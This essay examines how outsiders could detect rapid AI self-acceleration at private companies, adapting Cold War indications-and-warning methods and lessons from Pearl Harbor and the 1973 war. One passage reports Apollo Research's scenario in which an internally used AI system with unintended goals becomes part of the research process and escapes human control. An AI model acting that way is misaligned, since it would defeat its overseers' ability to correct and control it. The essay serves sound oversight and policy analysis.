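# Public warning indicators for rapid AI self-acceleration when the best evidence is inside private companies

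## What outsiders are trying to detect, and why companies see it first

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models to help build the next ones. If this help speeds up progress, and that progress produces models even better at AI research, the pace could keep rising without a matching increase in staff or money. Self-acceleration is a rise in the pace of AI progress caused by AI systems' own contribution to the research. The loop behind it, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn improve their successors, is called recursive self-improvement. A warning indicator is an observable event or quantity chosen in advance because it would change the estimated probability that a sharp self-acceleration is under way.

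I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the idea remained speculation for decades. In September 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, urged heads of government to prepare for one. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its first recommendation is that governments find out how far the companies have automated their research, which governments currently know little about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) starts from the premise that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

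### The stages of AI research and the feedback loop

A new model begins as a set of ideas about data, training procedure or design. Researchers try the ideas in small experiments and use the ones that work in a large training run. That run has two main stages: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Staff then test the result, and the company may release it.

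Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research between two kinds of job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, find bugs, collect data and build the simulated environments in which models practise. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of this work, took hold first in engineering. One company employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than one person could have built. Models also filter training data and grade the output of other models.

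Each such contribution creates a feedback loop, because the resulting model is then used to help develop the next one. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* calls this the software feedback loop and describes two others, one through chip design and one through chip production. The software loop is the hardest for outsiders to follow. A chip factory takes years to build and shows up in satellite pictures and order books, while a better training method may be a few hundred lines of code on a company's own servers.

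### Effective compute

Counting chips therefore captures only part of what goes into a model. The training compute of a model is the number of arithmetic operations its training takes. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same result as using a certain factor more computing power. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains in method:

- Older model: 10²⁵ operations × 1 = 10²⁵ effective operations
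- Newer model: 4 × 10²⁵ operations × 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁶ effective operations

An outsider with perfect knowledge of the hardware would see a fourfold increase here. The company would know that it was twelvefold.

The factors in the example are close to real yearly rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that pretraining methods have improved about threefold a year, with one estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. It also reports that, between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same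 multiplication but separately counts experimental compute, the computing power used to try out ideas. The distinction matters below because a shortage of chips might stop the loop by limiting experiments.

### Three quantities that indicators often confuse

How much research work AI does, how fast models improve, and how much of any speed-up AI causes can each rise without the others rising.

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal research work with only high-level supervision. This share does not directly measure research speed, because AI may have taken over tasks that already took little time, or progress may still be limited by the tasks that people do.

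The pace of AI progress can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. In April 2024, the best score began to rise about 90% faster. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. On a chart, a speedup from a new training method that people devised can look the same as the start of self-acceleration.

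Cause is the hardest of the three to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attributed about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, using a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI systems. If AI doubles a company's effective research labour and compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, and an observer who attributes the whole increase to AI is wrongly including the effect of the extra compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. But Tadepalli also argues that more productive researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more compute, so AI's share depends partly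 on whether the resulting growth in compute is counted as an effect of AI.

### Why the evidence appears inside companies first

A company can use its own logs, code repositories and computing bills to see what share of its work AI does. Outsiders rely on what the company decides to publish, and Toner and colleagues describe the public evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases".

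The public learns late how fast AI is advancing because of the release lag, the time between a model's first use inside a company and its public release. An internal model is one that a company has trained and may use itself but has not released. Participants at the CSET workshop confirmed that researchers often start working with new models before the public can. The lag may well grow, because a company that gains a competitive edge from automated research has a motive to keep the best model for that research to itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Safety concerns can also lengthen the lag. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too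 unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 2026, reported that staff at both companies worried about releasing their strongest models at all.

For a long time, outside tests were also timed to public releases. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticized companies and evaluators for borrowing this approach from consumer products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. When tests are tied to release, a company can use a model internally and retire it without the model ever being due for a test.

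Companies guard evidence about causes even more closely, because it consists largely of trade secrets. A list of compute multipliers with their sizes would show how much AI-written improvements had added, but it would also show rivals what to copy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories rarely share even data such as pretraining loss. Most experiments leave no public trace. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into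 work that did not directly shape any public product.

A company can see the data first without understanding them first. Much of what Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR reports that the company's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the consequences of this secrecy in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Apollo found almost no governance of that use. A company could therefore use a strong model to help develop a better one, then repeat the process with the improved model before releasing anything. Apollo warned that a system with goals its makers did not intend could become part of the research process and escape human control, or that a company could amass great power before anyone outside noticed.

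This argument describes what could happen, and some factors make it less likely. A company that holds back its models gives up revenue it needs for chips, so a long secret run would be expensive. People also leak information, and Mills's story relied on more than two dozen sources. But insiders choose when to leak, and an acceleration that took a few months might be well advanced by then.

### Would automation produce a large acceleration?

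Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automation could cause such an explosion even without new hardware. They start from the point when AI can do every task in AI research. The computing power used to train a leading model can then run copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands when they wrote and many millions within a few years. Those copies look for software improvements, and each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies. But easy discoveries tend to come first, so further improvements become harder to find.

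In a toy model of how the two forces compete, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware then runs two researchers.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
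| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder whether progress speeds up or slows down. Because the workforce doubles each time software doubles, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

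For image recognition, an analysis that Eth and Davidson use puts *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise this to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for gains after training. But all the historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is held fixed. That range includes the tipping point. Even below the tipping point, progress could be fast. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

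The main reason for doubt is that compute is scarce. Ideas need testing, and a million AI researchers with the same number of chips would have to wait to use them. Eth and Davidson reply that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Cunningham and colleagues point to work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that better methods have brought larger gains at large scale than at small scale. If the best ideas help only in ever bigger training runs, self-acceleration on fixed hardware would slow down. It is also possible that researchers found large-scale methods because growing companies were looking for them, and would find others if chips ran short. Nobody has yet distinguished between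 the two explanations.

Training time poses a similar problem, since a run can last months. Forethought argues that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for training a stronger model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

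Tasks that are hard to automate challenge the argument at its starting point. Suppose AI does four-fifths of the work instantly while people do the remaining fifth at their old pace. The whole project then goes only five times faster, however good the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues add a variant in which each advance creates a need for some new kind of human contribution that AI cannot yet make. GovAI researchers read the preliminary evidence as showing that feedback could overcome both hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns.

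Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. In their model, this happens when the product of three responses exceeds 1: how much methods gain from extra research effort, how much research effort gains from a more capable model, and how much capability gains from better methods. They set the first at 1, because methods and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, and the third at 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI over a period in which its models rose 16 points, or about 9% a point. The true value may be lower, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain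 per point has been increasing, so the current figure may be higher.

### How far evidence could settle the matter in advance

Field and colleagues found academic researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. More data will not necessarily settle the disagreement, because, as Toner and colleagues found at the CSET workshop, each camp holds assumptions that let it explain away results it did not expect. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. The camps also disagree about what a rising share of automated tasks means. One thinks it will help automate further tasks, while the other suspects that AI is completing the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and will only reach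 the next obstacle sooner.

Until a bottleneck appears, an observer cannot tell whether none exists or whether one has yet to slow progress. CSET's report concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. In one scenario it describes, an enormous acceleration happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act in the outside world. The time governments would then have to respond depends on how easily skill at AI research carries over to other fields. They would have some time if the systems needed fresh data and slow trial and error in each new field, but might have almost none if the systems learned quickly from little data. The workshop's participants still wanted companies' internal indicators collected, and judged that even incomplete data could make the situation considerably clearer.

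## How intelligence services build warning indicators

During the Cold War, governments also had to watch for an event that would start out of sight. From about 1948, US intelligence agencies listed steps the Soviet Union might take before going to war and looked for signs of each. Practitioners call this work indications and warning, and the classic account of it is Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). Grabo specialised in warning for three decades and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook.

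In outline, analysts define the event, list what must happen before it, and work out what each step would look like from outside. They then record what is normal, judge how strong the evidence from each sign would be, revise their estimate as signs appear, and warn someone who can act.

### From an event to a list of signs

Analysts can disagree about indicators because they haven't clearly defined the event they are trying to predict. The National Indications Center, the US office where Grabo worked, had a list of 123 indicators. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, tested whether such indicators could distinguish seven kinds of hostile action, ranging from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five experienced judges rated how strongly each of 28 indicators counted for or against each of the seven, on a scale from −2 to +2. They hardly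 agreed on some indicators. When they explained their ratings, part of the disagreement turned out to be about what the seven events meant, and much of it went away once they had settled the wording. Ramsey and Boerner then described each event by features such as the attacker, the area attacked, the weapons and the degree of surprise. "Rapid AI acceleration" needs a similarly specific definition, since it could mean faster research at one company or faster progress across the industry, and it could include speedups from any cause or only those produced by AI's own work.

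Analysts list the steps that come before a war. They start with logic and long precedent, since any army needs supplies, transport and an order to attack. They then add what they know of the particular state's military doctrine and its actions in its last real crisis. Soviet preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, led US analysts to refine their lists.

Analysts then have to turn each step into something a person could see or hear about. An entry such as "mobilisation of manpower" may become a dozen specific actions. Grabo distinguishes between an indicator, which is a step an adversary may take, and an indication, which is evidence that the adversary is taking it. She kept steps on the list even when analysts were unlikely to detect them, because a source might turn up by luck. Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the listed steps, and good intelligence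 will catch only some of those.

Grabo trusted steps that burden a country more than steps that take little effort, such as a threatening broadcast. Calling up half a million reservists takes workers out of the economy, and few governments would do it as a bluff.

### What is normal, and how much proof to demand

An indicator means little without a record of its normal level. Grabo estimates that things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst with no information could report every day that nothing unusual was happening and nearly always be right. A long run of correct reports that nothing is wrong is therefore poor evidence that a warning system works.

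Her favourite tool for spotting departures from normal was a chronology in which analysts enter each event under the date it happened, not the date they heard of it. This may show that preparations discovered weeks apart began together. The same correction matters for AI because companies release models some time after developing them, so a chart of models by release date shows each improvement late.

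Analysts also have to decide how much proof to demand. During the Vietnam War, specialists in enemy troop strength wanted positive identification of each unit, and took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in the South. During that time, North Vietnam's leaders were saying publicly that they needed thousands more men at the front. Analysts were slow to use these statements, partly because they tended to dismiss anything the enemy said as propaganda. Grabo's rule is that the activity analysts can prove is probably the minimum taking place.

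A lower standard of proof can lead to false alarms. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, some of the officials it had surprised most began to fear that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops massing on the Romanian border.

### Signs that separate one explanation from another

A sign's diagnosticity is how much more likely the sign is if the event is happening than if it is not. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer (1999) drew on cognitive psychology to help CIA analysts judge diagnosticity. His example is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever.

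In Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, analysts write the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits every explanation, whereas people more often pick a favourite explanation and collect support for it. The analysts remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well, because it doesn't help them choose between explanations. They then read down the columns and try to refute each explanation, because a long list of supporting facts proves little if the same facts support its rivals. Finally, they check how much their conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence that might be wrong.

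Missing evidence belongs in the table too. If an army would have to move fuel forward before attacking, and nobody has seen fuel moving, analysts need to ask whether the fuel has not moved or they could not have seen it move.

In the ratings that Ramsey and Boerner collected, limited war and guerrilla war had almost the same pattern of averages across eight of the indicators, so those indicators could barely separate the two. The judges also associated a sudden shift to softer Soviet propaganda with all-out war. Ramsey and Boerner thought such a shift could be an attempt to make the United States lower its guard.

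### Turning signs into a probability

Bayes' theorem is a way to combine such ratings. Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that self-acceleration is under way. They watch for an indicator that would appear 80% of the time if acceleration were under way and 30% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, acceleration would be under way in 100, and the indicator would appear in 80 of those. It would also appear in 270 of the other 900. Acceleration would therefore be under way in 80 of the 350 cases where the indicator appeared, or about 23%.

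The calculation is quicker in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if acceleration is under way ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and each appearance multiplies the odds by 80/30, or about 2.7.

| What observers find | Odds multiplied by | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
| One indicator appears | 2.7 | 23% |
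| Three independent indicators appear | 19 | 68% |
| Three indicators with one shared cause appear | about 2.7 | about 23% |
| One indicator is absent, and observers would have seen it | 0.29 | 3% |
| One indicator is not seen, and observers would notice it half the time | 0.71 | 7% |

Indicators are independent only if, once we know whether AI is accelerating its own development, one indicator gives no further information about the others. Suppose a better training method raises three benchmark scores. The scores would rise together whether or not AI was driving progress, so the second and third add almost no evidence of acceleration.

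Secrecy mostly weakens what observers can conclude from not seeing an indicator. If they would notice the indicator only half the time, not seeing it lowers the probability to 7% instead of 3%, while seeing it means as much as before. This holds only if the indicator is equally hard to see whether or not research is accelerating. If a company became more secretive as its research sped up, both seeing and not seeing the indicator would be less informative.

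Observers can learn more from one sign with few innocent explanations than from several common signs. For example, an indicator that appears in only half of real accelerations, but 2% of the time otherwise, would by itself raise the probability of an acceleration from 10% to about 74%.

Researchers have applied Bayes' theorem to past crises. The odds of a major Chinese intervention in the Korean War reached 3 to 1 in favour by mid-November 1950, less than two weeks before the main Chinese offensive. The odds that the Soviet Union had strategic missiles in Cuba went from more than 3 to 1 against in mid-September 1962 to even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the United States discovered them.

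Grabo, who reported both exercises, was cautious about them. People who rate evidence after the event cannot recreate the uncertainty of the time, and an analyst who dislikes the result can adjust the ratings until it feels right. She thought the exercises helped mainly by making people go through the evidence piece by piece and find out where they disagreed.

### Capability, intention and the decision to warn

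Under an old military rule, intelligence officers report what an actor can do (its capability) but not what it means to do (its intention). The rule suits a commander in the field, who must prepare for whatever the enemy could do. Political leaders also want to know what the enemy will do, and Grabo thought that analysts could often tell them. Capability is not always easier to judge than intention. In 1950, Chinese deployments to Manchuria, across the border from Korea, were probably at least double most estimates. A large enough build-up is also evidence of intention. In the spring of 1944, German commanders had good reason to think that the Allies meant to use the invasion force they had assembled in Britain.

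Such evidence is never proof, because leaders can change their minds or get what they want without fighting. Grabo therefore treats warning as a judgment of probability. She writes that merely ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". A simple count gives a vague rumour the same weight as a mobilisation, and several ticked items may have the same cause.

The wording of the judgment can also mislead. Sherman Kent, a US intelligence official, found that colleagues who wrote estimates together understood words such as "possible" and "unlikely" quite differently. On one scale that Grabo gives, "probable" means 60–90% and "improbable" means 10–40%. The 23% in the example above would be "improbable" on this scale, though a government might well want to prepare for a 23% chance of something catastrophic. Intelligence agencies also attach confidence levels to their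 estimates, but according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, national security staff outside the agencies often do not understand the difference between moderate and high confidence.

A warning must also reach someone who can act on it, and persuade them. By 15 November 1950, a US interagency committee had given substantial warning that China was likely to intervene in Korea on a large scale. The main Chinese offensive came eleven days later, and nobody had ordered the advancing US and allied forces to halt or prepare defences. Grabo considered this a failure of warning even though the committee's judgment was right. She found that officials are most receptive to early, uncertain warnings when they can respond with a modest first step, such as a diplomatic approach. Officials might similarly respond to an early warning about AI by requesting more data before considering any restriction.

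### Existing proposals for AI indicators

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that governments increasingly need strategic warning of new technologies, including their unintended uses. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, offers a broad set of indicators. It covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

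Sarma and colleagues propose tracking five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on compute, and abilities that matter for national security. Each bears on a question that divides forecasters, such as whether automating AI research could let AI speed up its own development. They consider this speed-up the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. They think annual assessments could be too slow, so they suggest following several imperfect measures in real time, including the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They want companies to monitor automation internally in standard formats, because outsiders' inferences from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

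They also rate existing signals for robustness, meaning consistency and independence rather than predictive accuracy. Trends in compute and investment rate high, while forecasts of a specific year for AGI rate low. This ranking is less useful for detecting self-acceleration because self-acceleration could come from software alone.

They recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, since AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. These recommendations are compatible if officials must reconsider their plans when a trigger is met but aren't committed to a particular action. The trigger also needs a precise definition. Anthropic's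 figure of 26% for August 2026 is about halfway to the 50% threshold if work done "with only high-level supervision" counts as "substantially automated", which nobody has established.

### A draft list for self-acceleration

A narrower list can start from a specific event, such as the pace of software progress at one company at least doubling within a year, mainly because of work by AI systems. Three other situations could look similar: people might find a better method, the company might add much more compute, or AI might take over a large share of the work without speeding up overall progress. The ratings below are rough judgments of how likely each sign would be in each of these four situations.

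| Indicator | Who can see it | Self-acceleration | Better method found by people | More compute | Automation without a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes most research tasks with little supervision | Company | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| AI systems produce most of the gains in compute multipliers | Company | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Pretraining loss falls faster than added compute explains | Company | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
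| The best public benchmark scores rise faster | Anyone, after the release lag | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Progress speeds up while research compute and staff stay flat | Company, and outsiders in part | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The company moves compute from paying customers to AI research | Company, and customers in part | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
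| The company holds back its best model for longer | Outsiders, usually in hindsight | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Benchmark scores are the easiest sign for the public to follow, but they help to rule out only one of the three alternatives. Pretraining loss is more useful when combined with evidence of whether people or AI produced the gains. An unexplained fall in loss counts against both extra compute and automation without a speed-up, and gains produced mainly by AI count against a method that people found. Both kinds of evidence are inside the company. Even so, a steady trend in loss would not rule out self-acceleration, because the gains might come from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

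Moving compute away from customers is the closest equivalent to calling up reservists, because the company gives up revenue to do it. A longer wait before release is weaker evidence, because safety concerns can cause it too. The indicators also overlap. A single better method could improve both pretraining loss and benchmark scores, so observers who treated the two as independent evidence would be too confident.

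### Where the doctrine fits badly

Military analysts had many wars to learn from, but self-acceleration has at most a few disputed cases, such as the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Neither the 10% starting probability nor the 80% detection rate in the example can therefore be derived from a historical record. The starting probability greatly affects the result. Three independent indicators of the same strength would raise a probability of 1% to only 16%, but would raise 30% to 89%.

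The rate of false alarms is easier to study. New training methods, rather than self-acceleration, may well explain the April 2024 speed-up in benchmark scores, so observers can check which of their indicators would have appeared then. Any that would have appeared would be weak evidence of self-acceleration today.

Grabo's analysts assumed that an adversary would try to surprise them. An AI company could accelerate without intending harm or even deciding to, simply because its staff keep adopting better tools. The pace also depends on whether each software improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which researchers can measure but not choose. Intention therefore matters less than it does in military warning, and measurement matters more. Companies also guard their secrets mainly from competitors, so they may agree to share evidence confidentially. Cold War analysts could rarely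 make such an arrangement with the Soviet general staff.

Unlike an invasion, which begins on a particular day, an acceleration may build up gradually. If the pace of research rose by 15% every quarter, each quarterly report would show only a modest change, but after two years the pace would have tripled. Observers therefore need to compare each figure with a fixed, dated baseline as well as with the previous quarter.

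Gradual change also makes it harder to say whether a warning came in time. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. A warning six months into a two-year acceleration would miss the start but could still give governments time to prepare for the fastest part.

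## Why earlier warnings failed, and how secret weapons programmes were found

Grabo's method assumes that someone collects the signs, reads them correctly and passes them to a leader who then acts. At least one of these steps failed in several of the best-documented surprises of the twentieth century, and historians still disagree about which. Most of their work concerns surprise attacks, but a smaller group of cases involves outsiders who tried to follow secret weapons research. Their position was closer to that of people watching AI companies, because they had to infer the state of technical work from whatever information got out.

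### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, and 2,403 Americans died. US codebreakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher for more than a year. By late November, officials in Washington and commanders in the Pacific knew war was close, but almost all of them expected it to begin much further west.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) attributes the surprise to a failure to distinguish signals from noise. Signals are clues to what the enemy is about to do, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory material around them. Analysts at the time could not tell them apart as historians can, because they did not know what would happen next. Between August and the attack, US codebreakers deciphered 20 Japanese messages about ship movements at Pearl Harbor, but also 23 about the Panama Canal and 59 about the Philippines.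 The messages about the Philippines were not a decoy, since Japan attacked there a few hours after Pearl Harbor. Security officials came to call the difficulty "the Roberta Wohlstetter problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

Wohlstetter argued that the United States had the evidence it needed but failed to pick it out from the rest. Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, replied in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) that the decisive signals were largely missing. Americans had plenty of evidence that war was coming but almost none about where. An earlier review essay in The New York Review of Books made a similar case, pointing out that no intercept mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, because Japanese couriers carried all such messages by hand and the attacking ships signalled to each other with flags and lamps.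 The National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* adds that US radio intelligence lost track of the Japanese carriers after 17 November, about a week before they sailed. The reviewer thought that to do better, the United States would have needed spies in Japanese ministries and regular flights over the Japanese fleet, and would have had to start years earlier.

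Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, fought six months later. By then, navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of JN-25, the main Japanese naval code, and knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called AF. To check that AF meant Midway Island, they had the garrison there broadcast that it was short of fresh water. They soon intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water. US aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the battle, and The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* calls the codebreaking instrumental in the victory. Levite concluded that good information does get used. The comparison is a little unfair to the commanders of 1941, because by June 1942 everyone already knew that Japan might attack.

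*Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker 2013), a history of the navy's codebreakers, gives a third account, somewhere between these two. It reports that US stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages between early September and 4 December 1941 but could not read them at the time. Codebreakers decrypted the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946. They described carriers practising torpedo attacks on anchored warships, rehearsing refuelling at sea and arranging to carry extra oil on deck, all of which suggested a naval target far from any Japanese base. The navy was short of codebreakers and had put most of them on diplomatic traffic. Parker thinks that putting them on the naval code instead might have averted the disaster. That depends on whether they could have broken the code in time, and they needed months when they did turn to it in mid-December.

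Commanders in Hawaii also lacked evidence that other Americans held. In September 1941 Washington learned that Japan had divided Pearl Harbor into five areas so that its agents could report more precisely where ships lay. Nobody told Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet. Kimmel did not tell the army commander, General Walter Short, that the navy had lost track of Japan's carriers. On 27 November Washington warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment, and Short replied that his command was on alert against sabotage. Washington never told him that this was not enough. On the morning of the attack, radar operators detected the approaching planes, and their lieutenant told them not to worry.

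Kimmel did get daily reports on Japanese fleet movements, which analysts worked out from call signs and radio traffic patterns without reading the messages. Commanders had little training in this kind of evidence, and Parker writes that they treated it as "more an elaborate rumor than trustworthy source material". In *Pearl Harbor*, an essay for CIA staff, A. R. Northridge also blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking. If Northridge is right, even a better collection of evidence might not have been believed, and something similar happened in Israel.

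### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Both had massed troops in plain view at the border, and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had an agent close to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. Israeli military intelligence, which wrote the national intelligence estimate, still judged war unlikely the day before the attack.

Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles to offset Israel's air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the conception". Reliable sources supported it when the analysts adopted it. During 1972, however, Sadat decided on a limited war to take a strip of the Sinai Peninsula under the protection of Egypt's air defences and force negotiations over the rest. He already had the weapons for this. Military intelligence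 missed the change, so it could go on explaining troop movements as exercises or as fear of an Israeli strike.

A false alarm had strengthened the assumption. In the spring of 1973, reports reached Israel that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war at considerable cost, despite the doubts of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. Egypt did not attack. Zvi Zamir, then head of the Mossad, had passed on a warning that led to a partial call-up of reserves. In Defense News' *40 Years Later*, he describes the warning as premature and regrets it, because sceptics later used it against his source.

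The quiet May was only weak evidence for the assumption, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials initially thought the assumption had a 50% chance of being right. If it was right, the chance of May passing without war was perhaps 98%. If it was wrong, the chance might still be 70%, because Sadat could choose another month. The quiet May should then have raised the probability that the assumption was right from 50% to 98 ÷ (98 + 70), or about 58%. It improved Zeira's reputation much more than that, because he had been right when nearly everyone around him was preparing for war.

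In the autumn the evidence came in quickly, but to different people:

| Date in 1973 | Evidence | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Syria is massing tanks and anti-aircraft missiles at an unprecedented rate | The general staff and Dayan | Dayan asks about a limited Syrian attack and visits the front |
| Late September | King Hussein of Jordan gives a warning, though accounts differ on how explicit it was | Prime minister Golda Meir | The official estimate does not change |
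| Night of 4–5 October | Families of Soviet advisers leave Syria | Military intelligence | Zeira finds no good explanation but keeps the estimate |
| Night of 4–5 October | The Egyptian agent's handler urgently asks for a meeting with Zamir | Zamir and his aide | Zamir flies to London to see the agent |
| 5 October | Five of six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria think war certain or highly likely | The research department | Its written estimate lists the signs and still calls war improbable |
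| 6 October, 03:50 | The agent reports an attack that day | Meir | Israel begins a large mobilisation that morning |

The agent was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the previous Egyptian president. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that he put the chance of attack at 99%, allowing 1% for Sadat changing his mind. Marwan expected the attack in the evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon. Meir therefore had roughly ten hours, while the army's plans counted on about two days' notice to call up the reserves. She could have known earlier that something was wrong. Zamir's aide told the postwar inquiry that he had read the handler's telegram as a warning of war, but according to The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures*, the Mossad failed to pass the alert on.

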